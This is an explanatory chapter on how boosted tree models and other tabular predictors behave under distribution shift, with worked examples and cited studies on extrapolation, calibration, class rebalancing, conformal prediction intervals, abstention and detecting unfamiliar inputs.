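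Neural networks don't always continue trends either. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on images and text that differed more and more from the training data. The outputs often drifted toward the constant prediction with the lowest average loss on the training data. For a yes-or-no question, this is the share of positive cases in that data. A network that followed this pattern on Kumar's earthquake data would drift toward 42%, the share of sites that spread. A boosted model instead repeats its prediction at the edge of the training data, which may be the most confident prediction it makes. Kang and colleagues studied inputs with many dimensions, so their result may not apply to a table with four columns.

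### Ordinary values in a new combination

A leaf's box has limits only on the features tested along its path. In the two-tree model, the leaf for shallow groundwater and strong shaking covers sites at any distance from a river bank. Suppose that all the training sites in that leaf were within a kilometre of a river bank. The leaf's value of 0.5 then comes entirely from sites near rivers, while the other tree's value of −0.3 for distant sites comes from places with deeper groundwater or weaker shaking. For a distant site with shallow groundwater and strong shaking, the model adds the two values and gets 0.20, a probability of 55%. No training case had this combination of features, so the sum is right only if distance has the same effect under strong shaking as under weak shaking. The output does not show that the training data contained no such sites.

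Most cells in a realistic model contain no training data. The thresholds in Kumar's full model can divide the input space into as many as 10^11 cells, so even a million training sites would occupy at most about one cell in 100,000. Many of the empty cells lie close to data and get sensible values from their neighbours, but others combine corrections that the trees learned in quite different regions. Islam and Mohammed point out that a single regression tree can never predict above the largest training value, but a sum of trees has no such exact limit, because upward corrections from several regions can add up in a cell that no training case reached. In their 48 fits, the highest prediction for the total was 0.95 times the largest training value.

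*Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict for combinations of feature values missing from the training data. It compared LightGBM with a model that adds up smooth curves, called splines, for single features and pairs of features. The additive form should help because a gap in a space of ten features rarely leaves a gap in the values of any one feature or pair, so the model still has data for each of its curves.

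A search algorithm made each hole by moving all the cases in a connected interior region of the dataset to the test set. It looked for the region that a simpler model, trained on the remaining cases, predicted worst. This produced hard test sets for 40 regression datasets. Dimitriadis and colleagues then excluded datasets on which both models failed inside the hole, both did very well there, or both had already done badly on the ordinary test set. On the remaining 22, R² fell by an average of 0.247 less for the spline model than for LightGBM. A bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the datasets, gave p = 0.006, and an ordinary t-test gave p = 0.023.

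The average depends heavily on a few datasets. LightGBM lost less than the splines on four of the 22. Two others, laptop prices and treasury data, account for 62% of the total difference, and the median difference is only 0.12. On laptop prices, neither model predicted usefully inside the hole, with an R² of −0.01 for the splines and −2.36 for LightGBM.

The exclusions matter even more, because putting back either of two datasets of computer activity would reverse the sign of the average. The spline model's R² inside the hole was −111 and −232 on these datasets, while LightGBM's was about −5.5 on both. The rules removed them because both models failed. A user might therefore prefer the splines to reduce typical losses but the trees to limit the worst case. The comparison also does not show whether smoothness or the additive form produced the splines' usual advantage, because LightGBM differs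 from the spline model in both. Testing boosted trees of depth two, which have the additive form without the smoothness, on the same holes would help to separate the two explanations.

### A value that was never missing in training

A missing value can send a case down a branch that no training data helped to choose, even when all its other features are ordinary. If groundwater depth was recorded for every training site, the software's tie-breaking rule determines the default branch for a site where it is missing. For such a site with strong shaking, more than a kilometre from a river bank, the two-tree model gives 0.20 (yes) if the default is the shallow branch and −0.25 (no) if it is the deep branch.

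If the software breaks every tie in the same direction, a missing depth is treated as below every threshold or above every threshold, so a broken sensor gets the same prediction as the shallowest or deepest groundwater in the data. The H2O library instead sends missing values down the larger branch, which treats them more like a typical depth, but neither rule makes the prediction less confident.

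A missing value can produce stranger results when the feature was missing for a few training cases, because the learned directions for missing values can differ between nodes. In the earlier variant where both trees test groundwater, a missing depth can follow the low branch of the 1.0-metre test and the high branch of the 2.5-metre test, which gives a score that no measured depth could produce. Some data loggers also write −999 when a reading fails. The model processes this as an ordinary number below every threshold, so it scores the site as if the groundwater were very shallow.

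### A changed relation between features and outcome

A model can also go wrong on inputs that look exactly like its training data, most simply when the outcome becomes rarer or more common. *Targeted cystatin C testing for large negative eGFR discordance* describes an XGBoost model that predicts which adults with diabetes would appear to have much worse kidney function if the laboratory measured the protein cystatin C in addition to the usual creatinine. This discrepancy occurred in 18.3% of patients in the development data but only 6.9% of those in an independent group.

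The model still ranked the new patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.806, against 0.661 for a simpler set of clinical features. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.600 to 0.258, but a random ranking scores about the same as the prevalence on this measure, and prevalence was lower in the new group. The model scored roughly 3.3 times as high as chance in development and 3.7 times as high in the new group.

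The main problem was that the model overestimated risk. If the fall in prevalence from 18.3% to 6.9% had been the only change, every score would have been too high by 1.11 on the log-odds scale, and a predicted risk of 20% should have been about 8%. For a clinic that tested everyone with a predicted risk above 10% or 12%, net benefit was slightly negative (−0.0007 and −0.0122, respectively), so testing nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, would have been marginally better.

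Linear models can have these losses too. *Development and External Validation of Machine Learning Models for Ionized Calcium Estimation* applied two unchanged models to patients at a second hospital. R² fell from about 0.50 to 0.40 for XGBoost and from 0.46 to 0.36 for linear regression. The average absolute error got smaller for both, probably because calcium levels varied less at the second hospital. Comparisons over longer periods do not consistently favour either boosted trees or logistic regression. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes boosted trees, trained on data from 2015 to 2017, whose probabilities lost more accuracy than those of logistic regression at new hospitals in 2018 and 2019. It also describes an XGBoost mortality model that kept an AUC of 0.892 at a separate dialysis centre, where logistic regression continued to overestimate risk.

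Training a new model at each site removes one cause of the problem, but performance can still differ between sites. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, sells a tool that warns of sepsis. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the tool's second version is a boosted tree ensemble that each site trains on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 and many false alarms.

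### How large the losses are across many tasks

Real shifts usually mix new inputs, new combinations and changed relations. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) introduced the standard attempt to measure them on tables, a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no tasks called TableShift. Each task excludes one kind of case from training, such as patients with a certain type of insurance, then tests the model both on those cases and on new cases of the kinds it was trained on. The table gives the results for the better of XGBoost and LightGBM on seven of the tasks.

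| Prediction | What differs in the shifted test | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | −34.49 |
| Borrower repays a home-equity loan | Outside estimate of credit risk | −22.58 |
| Patient dies in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | −6.30 |
| Sepsis begins within six hours | Length of stay | −6.05 |
| Child has high blood lead | Household poverty | −5.12 |
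| Person votes in a presidential election | Region | −2.58 |
| Employed adult earns $56,000 or more | Region | −1.25 |

Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks on which well-tuned models lost accuracy, so these figures don't show how much loss to expect from an average shift. Across the 15 tasks and 19 methods, accuracy on ordinary test data had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on shifted data. No method, including several designed to be robust to shifts, consistently beat boosted trees. The robust methods had a smaller gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy, mainly because they did worse on the ordinary data. The practical advice in 2023 was therefore to choose the model with the highest accuracy on ordinary data. However, part of the correlation probably exists because some tasks are easier than others on both kinds of data.

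Accuracy also fell more when the outcome's frequency changed more (correlation about 0.7). Part of this follows from how accuracy is calculated. A rule that always predicts "no" loses 20 percentage points of accuracy when the share of positive cases rises from 20% to 40%. AUC does not depend on how common the outcome is.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUC for nine foundation models, including several versions of TabPFN and TabICL, on the loan, voting and blood-lead tasks. The gaps in AUC between ordinary and shifted data ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 and were largest for blood lead and smallest for voting. The gap was only moderate on the loan task, where boosted trees had lost more than 22 points of accuracy. This makes sense if much of that loss came from a change in the share of people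 who repaid.

Loza and colleagues conclude that all nine models degrade under shift, though one of their breakdowns includes a few cases in which a model did slightly better on the shifted data. Two of the nine, TabFM and LimiX, needed too much computation to run on the voting data. As with the older methods, models that did better on ordinary data also tended to do better on shifted data. The study included no boosted trees, so it can't show whether they are more or less robust than these pretrained models. The results do suggest that pretraining on huge numbers of tables has not stopped models from degrading under shift.

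### Features and physical models that carry the trend

One remedy is to combine features so that new cases fall inside the range of the training data. Liquefaction, for example, depends on how strongly the ground shakes relative to the soil's resistance, so an engineer might give the model the ratio of the two. A site with record shaking and unusually strong soil could then have an ordinary ratio. This works only as far as the physical relation behind the ratio holds. Taking the logarithm of a single feature doesn't help, because a tree uses only the order of the values.

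Islam and Mohammed's successful fixes follow the same principle. Dividing every series by its own average level before training cut the error for the company's total from 97.8% to 5.4%, and the error on the Walmart data from 99.8% to 8.2%. Predicting the change from the same month a year earlier and adding it to that month's known value gave errors of 11.0% and 10.0%, respectively. The choice between the two methods depends on how far ahead the model must forecast. When they fed each forecast back in as an input for the next month, the first method's error on the Walmart data rose to 17.9%, while the second's stayed at 10.0%.

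Predicting a yearly change is a simple case of a more general remedy, in which another model predicts the trend and the trees learn only its errors. Boosting suits this because a physical formula can supply the starting value for each case and the trees can fit the residuals. Suppose a formula predicts that the ground will move 1.0 metre at the edge of the training data, and the trees have learned to subtract 0.2. If a stronger earthquake raises the formula's prediction to 2.5 metres, the combined model predicts 2.3. Trees alone would still predict 0.8. But the correction is constant outside the data, so if the formula's error grows with the size of the movement, subtracting 0.2 is no longer enough. The trees also cannot correct a formula that stops being valid beyond the range in which engineers tested it.

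### Leaves that are not constant

A small model can also replace the constant in each leaf. A linear leaf fits a straight line to its training cases and extends that line beyond the data. Numata and Tanaka (2020), in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees*, tried this in a variant of a random forest that predicts how well chemicals dissolve in water. For compounds outside the well-covered region, R² was 0.843 with linear leaves, 0.837 for an ordinary random forest and 0.851 for another forest with constant leaves. These differences are within the noise. The linear leaves did clearly better on one heavily chlorinated compound, which was less soluble than any in the training data. Solubility in that family falls steadily as the number of chlorine atoms rises, so the linear leaves could extend the trend.

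Islam and Mohammed tested LightGBM's optional linear leaves on their forecasting problem. With absolute error as the training loss, the forecast error stayed at 99.9%. With squared error as the loss, it ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the random seed. A line fitted to a few cases can have almost any slope, and outside the training data there are no cases to correct it.

Gaussian-process leaves are meant to show how uncertain a tree's predictions are outside the training data. A Gaussian process is a model that gives both a prediction and a variance, and the variance grows with distance from the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) puts one in each leaf of a single tree. Near the leaf's training cases, the tree still predicts their average. For cases farther away, the prediction shifts gradually to that of the Gaussian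 process.

The clearest test by Andonovikj and colleagues used a linear function of three features, with each feature between 0 and 1 in training and between 1.3 and 2 in the test. Apart from noise, the output never exceeded 6 in training and was at least 7.8 in the test, so constant leaves could not predict values that high. The Gaussian-process leaves did much better. But a linear trend is easy to extrapolate, and the evidence on real problems is weaker. The new leaves had lower error on 14 of 20 ordinary datasets, but Andonovikj and colleagues chose the form of the Gaussian process by its error on the test data, which biases the comparison in its favour. Very far from the training data, the most common forms also return to a constant, with wide uncertainty. The method has not yet been shown to work in boosted ensembles, where hundreds of such leaves would contribute to every prediction.

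Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, use the statistics of extreme events to predict outside the training data. They rescale a feature and the outcome so that the relation between them becomes nearly linear close to the edge of the data, then extend that line past the edge. Inside the data they use a random forest. Under their assumptions about the tails of the distributions, the relative error stays small for some distance beyond the largest observation. With several features, the method assumes that their effects add up, so it would miss an interaction that appears only in extreme conditions.

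### When a constant is the safer choice

Buriticá and Engelke note that models of insurance losses and fire risk often assume a constant effect above the largest observation, or exclude such cases altogether. Holding predictions constant limits the damage from a bad input. The two-tree model can't give a probability below 40% or above 67%, whatever the sensor readings. A flexible curve can go far wrong where it has no data, as the spline model did with an R² of −232. Prediction intervals can't replace this limit, because intervals calibrated on the old data can lose their coverage on the new data.

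Whether a constant prediction beyond the training data is safe depends on which error is dangerous. If the model triggers an alarm and its prediction at the edge of the data is already above the alarm level, repeating that prediction keeps the alarm on. If the model is used to set the height of a flood wall, repeating the largest flood in the training data makes the wall too low. The same model can be safe at one site and unsafe at another. With shallow groundwater and a river bank nearby, the two-tree model predicts spreading at 0.42 g and above. With deep groundwater and no river bank within a kilometre, it predicts no spreading at 0.42 g or even at 5 g. An engineer who knows that such strong shaking is possible there could override the model, or add a physical formula that keeps raising the predicted risk as shaking increases.

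## Probabilities, prediction intervals and abstention

Anyone who acts on a prediction needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. For a yes-or-no question, the model's probability should provide this if the model is calibrated. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition: of the cases to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are positive, and the same holds for every other value. Good ranking does not guarantee calibration. Halving every probability from a calibrated model leaves its AUC unchanged but makes it miscalibrated. Calibration does not guarantee good ranking either, since a model that gives every patient the average risk is calibrated but does not separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

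### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that missing a case of sepsis costs five times as much as a false alarm, and that correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient whose probability of sepsis is q, raising the alarm has an expected cost of 1 − q and staying silent has an expected cost of 5q. The alarm is cheaper when q is above 1/6, or 16.7%. In general, if a false alarm costs C_F and a miss costs C_M, the threshold is

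$$q^{*}=\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}$$

The score threshold is ln(C_F/C_M), which is −1.61 for these costs, so the decision boundary depends on the costs as well as on the trees. In the two-tree model of lateral spreading, even the safest box has a score of −0.40, which is above the threshold, so an engineer who relied on the model at these costs would treat every site as dangerous.

The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives a credit example with the same costs and puts the threshold at 1/5, which is the odds; the corresponding probability is 1/6. It notes that the rule assumes a calibrated model and representative data. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the expected cost is 0.8 with an alarm and 1.0 without one, so raising the alarm is better. But if the true risk of such patients is 10%, the expected costs are 0.9 and 0.5, and it is better not to raise the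 alarm.

### Why long boosting makes a model overconfident

XGBoost divides the gradient sum in each leaf by H + λ, where H is the sum of q(1 − q) over the leaf's cases and q is each case's predicted probability. The term q(1 − q) is the slope of the S-shaped curve that converts scores to probabilities, which flattens as the probability nears 0 or 1. A case contributes 0.25 to H at a probability of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. H therefore shrinks toward zero as the predictions in a leaf become more confident, even if the number of cases stays the same.

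In a leaf with n cases, all positive and all with the same current probability q, the gradients sum to −n(1 − q) and H is nq(1 − q). Without the penalty λ, the leaf value is therefore 1/q, which is always at least 1. Each round then adds at least the learning rate to the score, however high q already is, so the probability keeps climbing toward 100%. With λ = 1 and n = 100, the leaf value falls to 0.50 at q = 99% and to 0.09 at q = 99.9%. The minimum child weight also helps limit this growth, because it rules out leaves with a very small H.

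Without such limits, the model predicts probabilities near 0 or 1 in regions where new cases will still be mixed. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) reports this on eight datasets for full-depth trees boosted with logistic loss. The trees soon separated the two classes perfectly in training and pushed the probabilities toward 0 and 1, and the average test loss was 0.50. AdaBoost, an older boosting method, pulled predictions away from 0 and 1 instead, but after recalibration its loss was only 0.38. XGBoost's default depth of six makes perfect separation less likely, though thousands of rounds on a small dataset can still produce it.

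The best number of rounds for ranking may be too many for calibration. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the loss into calibration error, which a suitable correction of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. The two are often lowest at different points in training, so stopping at the lowest total loss is a compromise. They recommend correcting the probabilities provisionally after each round, stopping where the corrected loss is lowest, and then recalibrating the chosen model. In tests that included XGBoost, this method helped on most of the 65 tables with at least 10,000 rows, but the results on smaller tables were unclear.

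### Rare events and reweighting

A small H causes a different problem when the outcome is rare. Suppose a leaf holds twenty machines, each with a current failure probability of 0.1%, and one of them fails. The gradients sum to −0.98 and H is only 0.02. Without λ, the leaf value is 49, enough to turn a probability of 0.1% into near certainty. With λ = 1, it is 0.96. The default minimum child weight rules out such a leaf, but users may lower it to learn from rare failures. XGBoost's maximum delta step setting caps the leaf value directly. The XGBoost documentation suggests a cap between 1 and 10 when one class is extremely rare.

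Many teams instead rebalance the training data by repeating positive cases, dropping negative ones or giving the positives more weight. This changes the event rate the model learns. If rebalancing raises the share of positive cases from π to one half, a well-fitted model's score rises by ln((1 − π)/π) for everyone. At a prevalence of 4%, the increase is 3.18, and a patient with a true risk of 4% gets a prediction of 50%. With the sepsis costs above, the alarm would sound for anyone with a true risk over 0.8%.

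In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. One task was to find undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the people had. When they repeated the positive cases until the classes were equal in size, XGBoost's AUC stayed at 0.83, but its calibration intercept, roughly the correction the score needs, went from −0.20 to −3.27, close to the shift the formula predicts. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the 0-or-1 outcome, rose from 0.027 to 0.162, whereas giving everyone a risk of 4% would have scored about 0.04.

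Across all the datasets and models, none of the three rebalancing methods reliably improved AUC. The one clear gain was for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Dropping negative cases raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues advise training on the original data and moving the threshold to catch more cases. XGBoost's *Notes on Parameter Tuning* similarly state that users who need the right probability "cannot re-balance the dataset", though those who care only about AUC may reweight the classes. An older paper, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, argues that changing the class balance has little effect on standard decision-tree classifiers anyway.

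Subtracting ln((1 − π)/π) from the score, which should undo the shift, does not work for every tree ensemble. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) shows, using wildfire prediction, that the correction fails for random forests trained on undersampled data. After correction, the average predicted risk still depended on the sampling rate and on how many features the forest considered at each split. The corrected probabilities therefore need checking against cases with the original event rate.

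### Recalibration

Recalibration learns a function that maps the trees' output to a better probability, without changing the trees. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, while isotonic regression can fit any step function that never decreases. Both need cases that the trees did not train on, because a boosted model may separate its training cases perfectly. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling worked better with fewer than about 2,000 calibration cases, since isotonic regression is flexible enough to fit noise.

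When only the event rate has changed, shifting every score by the same amount may be enough to correct the probabilities. The kidney function model in the previous section needed 1.11 subtracted from every score. A sample of 300 local patients would include about 21 positive cases, enough to estimate that shift to within about 0.5.

For a carefully tuned model with no known distortion, recalibration may not help. Berta and colleagues' *CalArena* benchmark has 832 experiments on yes-or-no predictions from established models, including XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The original predictions beat a randomly chosen recalibration method about half the time, and the best methods did so only about 60% of the time. Methods that sort predictions into bins made the predictions worse on average, partly because they give the same probability to cases the model had ranked differently.

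*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) reports that the best recalibration methods cut logistic loss by about 14% on average across 21 kinds of classifier. Platt scaling cut it by almost 10% but improved only half of the individual results. The gains came largely from weaker models, and CatBoost usually got worse. Part of that decline may have occurred because setting aside calibration cases left less data for training. A team can check whether recalibration helps its own model by comparing the Brier score before and after on a separate test set.

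### Intervals from boosted trees

An ordinary boosted model that predicts a quantity, such as the remaining life of an engine, returns one number with no indication of its likely error. A prediction interval gives a lower and an upper limit. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. Very wide intervals can easily achieve high coverage, so Landsgesell and colleagues pair coverage with sharpness, or how narrow the intervals are.

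Trees trained with quantile loss predict the limits of an interval directly. For the 97.5% quantile, the loss is 0.975 for each unit by which the prediction is too low and 0.025 for each unit by which it is too high. The total loss is lowest when 97.5% of the outcomes lie below the prediction. This quantile is the upper limit of a 95% interval, and a second model, trained for the 2.5% quantile, predicts the lower limit. The method assumes no particular distribution, but each limit depends on the few cases near the extremes.

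NGBoost assumes that the outcome follows a normal distribution and trains trees to predict its mean μ and the logarithm of its standard deviation σ. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, give the gradient for log σ as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{2}$$

With a normal distribution, NGBoost predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each case, which give a 95% interval of μ ± 1.96σ. If the error is twice σ, the natural gradient of the negative log-likelihood with respect to log σ is −1.5, and training raises σ. If there is no error, the gradient is +0.5, and training lowers σ. NGBoost can therefore learn that some kinds of case are noisier than others, but its interval doesn't indicate when the training data contained no cases of a certain kind.

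Malinin and colleagues call this missing part knowledge uncertainty, as opposed to data uncertainty, which is noise that remains however much training data the model has. They estimate knowledge uncertainty by training ten boosted models with different random seeds and measuring how much their predictions differ. When the models predict a quantity, the total variance is the variance of the ten means plus the average of the ten predicted variances, and the first term is the knowledge uncertainty. For classes, they use entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. If two models both predict 50%, the total entropy is 0.69 and none of it comes from disagreement. If one predicts 5% and the other 95%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.69, but 0.49 of it comes from disagreement.

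### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage, under one assumption about the data. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps for 95% coverage:

1. Train the model on part of the data and keep n cases aside for calibration.
2. Compute the absolute error of the model on each calibration case and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
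3. Multiply n + 1 by 0.95 and round up to get k. The margin m is the k-th smallest error.
4. For a new case, predict as usual and report the prediction plus or minus m.

With 99 calibration cases, k is 95. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the hundred cases is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th calibration error. This holds even for a poor model, although its intervals will be wide. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, k exceeds the number of cases, so the interval must be infinite.

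The coverage guarantee applies to the average over all cases, so a model can satisfy it while covering 98% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. Conformalized quantile regression lets the interval width vary between cases. It starts with lower and upper limits fitted with quantile loss, measures how far the calibration outcomes fall outside them, and moves both limits by the resulting margin.

Repeated measurements can break exchangeability even without a distribution shift. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested this on jet engine data with many rows per engine. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, split conformal prediction covered 96% of outcomes on new engines. When they set aside random rows, coverage fell to 90%, and to 78% in the worst band of remaining life.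 A model makes smaller errors on further rows from engines it was trained on, so calibrating on those rows made the intervals too narrow. By the same reasoning, hospital data need to be split by patient.

### Twelve methods under three degrees of shift

In their main experiment, Lawal and colleagues compare 12 ways of making 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. The datasets cover concrete strength, building heating load, power plant output, yacht hull resistance, wear in a ship's gas turbine, the remaining life of jet engines and air-quality sensor readings. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds and allowed its settings to be tuned only on the training conditions.

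The tests had three levels of difficulty. The ordinary test split the data randomly. Under soft shift, training and test data covered the same range on most datasets, but the test data included more cases from one end, such as hotter days. Under hard shift, models had to predict beyond the training range on five datasets, such as for concrete older than 28 days. The jet-engine test introduced an unseen type of fault, and the air-quality test used data from December onward, after the models had trained on earlier months.

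The table shows average coverage over the seven datasets. The width is a fraction of the full range of the outcome.

| Method | Ordinary test | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Neural network with random dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
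| Ensemble of five neural networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Neural network, quantile loss | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| LightGBM, quantile loss | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Split conformal, LightGBM | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformalized quantiles, LightGBM | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
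| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal, LightGBM | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 (answered cases only) | 0.36 (answered cases only) |

On the ordinary test, all four conformal methods had coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset. Conformal calibration clearly helped LightGBM's quantile intervals, which had coverage of only 0.81 without it. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always answer had average coverage between 0.40 and 0.75. Their coverage was much lower beyond the training range (0.46 on average) than on the new engine fault and the winter sensor data (0.81). Lawal and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the methods under hard shift, but with seven datasets they could easily have missed a real difference.

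The building data give the clearest example of trees failing to extrapolate. Heating load rises with the area of glass, and the models were trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing, then tested on buildings with 40%. The quantile forest and conformalized LightGBM predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value they had learned at 25%, but the true average was 25.4. Prediction intervals from NGBoost, the quantile forest and LightGBM with quantile loss each contained 2% of the outcomes, compared with 3% for split conformal prediction and 4% for conformalized quantiles. On the yacht data, none of these methods produced an interval that contained the outcome.

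The interval stops changing because its limits also come from trees. Beyond the last threshold, the predicted mean, the predicted quantiles and NGBoost's σ all stay constant while the true value keeps changing. Conformal calibration adds a margin, but that margin is based on the small errors found in buildings with glazing similar to the training data. More calibration cases of the same kind would only make the estimate of this small margin more precise. Setting a margin large enough for 40% glazing requires data from buildings with such glazing or physical knowledge of how heat loss grows.

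Gaussian processes avoided some of these failures by widening their intervals far from the data. How much they widen depends on a setting called the kernel, which the training data can't determine for regions they don't contain. With one kernel, the intervals contained every outcome in the ship turbine test but were twice as wide as the outcome's entire range. Across all the methods that Lawal and colleagues tuned, improvements on validation data from the training conditions were almost uncorrelated with improvements under hard shift (correlation 0.04).

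These results probably exaggerate the usual loss, since each hard test left out a whole region or regime. Training sets were also capped at 3,000 rows, and several datasets came from simulators. But more rows from the same range would not have prevented the frozen intervals, because their cause does not depend on sample size.

### What abstention costs

Weighted conformal prediction can return an infinite interval, which Lawal and colleagues count as an abstention. The method trains a classifier to tell the calibration inputs from the new ones and gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. The new case also has a weight. If this exceeds 5% of the total, no finite margin can reach 95% coverage and the interval becomes infinite, as it does in the ordinary method with fewer than 19 calibration cases.

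Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of the cases on average, and on 98% in the five tests beyond the training range. Abstaining is right when the calibration data contain nothing relevant, but the few answers the method does give are not necessarily safe. On the concrete data, it answered only 3% of the cases, and its intervals covered the true value in 67% of those. Under soft shift, it abstained on 54% of the building cases and 76% of the yacht cases, because a few calibration cases had most of the weight. Lawal and colleagues knew the exact weights for six of the soft-shift tests, but using them did not reduce abstention.

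For a yes-or-no decision, the rule that minimizes expected loss can include abstention. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 5, and a doctor's review, which we assume is always right, has a loss of 0.4. If q is the predicted risk, staying silent has the lowest expected loss when 5q is below 0.4, so when q is under 8%. Raising an alarm has the lowest expected loss when 1 − q is below 0.4, so when q is over 60%. Cases in between should go to the doctor. The rule relies on q being calibrated, so patients unlike those in the training data need a separate check.

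Reviewers also have limited time. If a model handles 1,000 cases a day and abstains on 850, reviewing those at ten minutes each takes about 142 hours a day. A hospital or plant without that capacity will rush the reviews or ignore some of them, and the cost per review will no longer be 0.4. A test report should therefore give the abstention rate next to the coverage on answered cases, and describe what happens to the unanswered ones.

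### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement between several boosted models is the best-tested detector that works with trees directly. Malinin and colleagues also built a "virtual ensemble" from a single model of 1,000 trees. They treated the running total after every fiftieth tree in the second half of training as a separate model, so measuring disagreement takes almost no extra computation. To test the detectors, they mixed each test set with rows from an unrelated dataset and measured how well each detector separated the two. The table gives the mean AUC over their datasets, where 0.5 is chance.

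| Type of task | Total uncertainty of one model | Disagreement among ten models | Disagreement in a virtual ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (8 datasets) | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Regression (10 datasets) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

A single model's uncertainty was a poor warning of unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement among ten models was much better, though it did slightly worse than chance on a dataset about the motion of a robot arm. The virtual ensemble worked for classification but was hardly better than chance for regression. Malinin and colleagues suspect this is because their classification datasets had categorical features, which seem to make the partial models more varied. Disagreement was no better than one model's total uncertainty at finding errors on familiar inputs.

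Rows from an unrelated dataset are also easier to spot than a new kind of patient. Disagreement has a further limit in tree ensembles, because every member's prediction is constant beyond the outermost thresholds, so their disagreement is too. Ten models of lateral spreading would disagree no more about shaking of 50 g than about shaking just above their highest threshold. A range check on each feature catches such values, so it complements a detector based on disagreement.

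The classifier used in weighted conformal prediction can also detect changes in the inputs. It learns directly from the new inputs and can detect a new combination of ordinary values, but it needs a batch of new cases first. It can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. When a new type of fault appeared in the jet engines, the sensor readings still overlapped with the old ones, and the method gave an answer in 63% of cases. Coverage in those cases was 0.97, but this was not guaranteed.

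Detecting a changed relation requires true outcomes. Across the methods and datasets that Lawal and colleagues tested, coverage fell most where point predictions got worse (rank correlation 0.74), so a rise in average error is a useful sign that the intervals have failed. For the air-quality sensor, the conformalized LightGBM intervals covered between 0.86 and 0.93 in each month from December to March, compared with at least 0.93 on held-out hours from before December. A few weeks of reference measurements in December could have revealed the problem, which no check on earlier data would have shown.

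## Jumps and reversals near the decision boundary

In the two-tree model of lateral spreading, consider a site with groundwater at 3 metres, shaking of 0.45 g and a river bank 999 metres away. Its score is 0.25, which is a probability of 56%, so the model predicts spreading. If the bank is one metre farther away, the score is −0.25, the probability is 44% and the model predicts no spreading. A logistic regression's prediction also changes at some distance, but its probability passes smoothly through 50%, so a user can see that the case is close. The two-tree model gives this site 56% whether the bank is 10 or 999 metres away, so a user can't tell from the output that a threshold is near.

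Small measurement errors can therefore change the decision. Suppose surveyed distances have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 metres. A site 995 metres from the bank has a 31% chance of being recorded at 1,000 metres or more. If sites are spread evenly over the first two kilometres, about 0.4% of them are recorded on the wrong side of the threshold, in roughly equal numbers each way.

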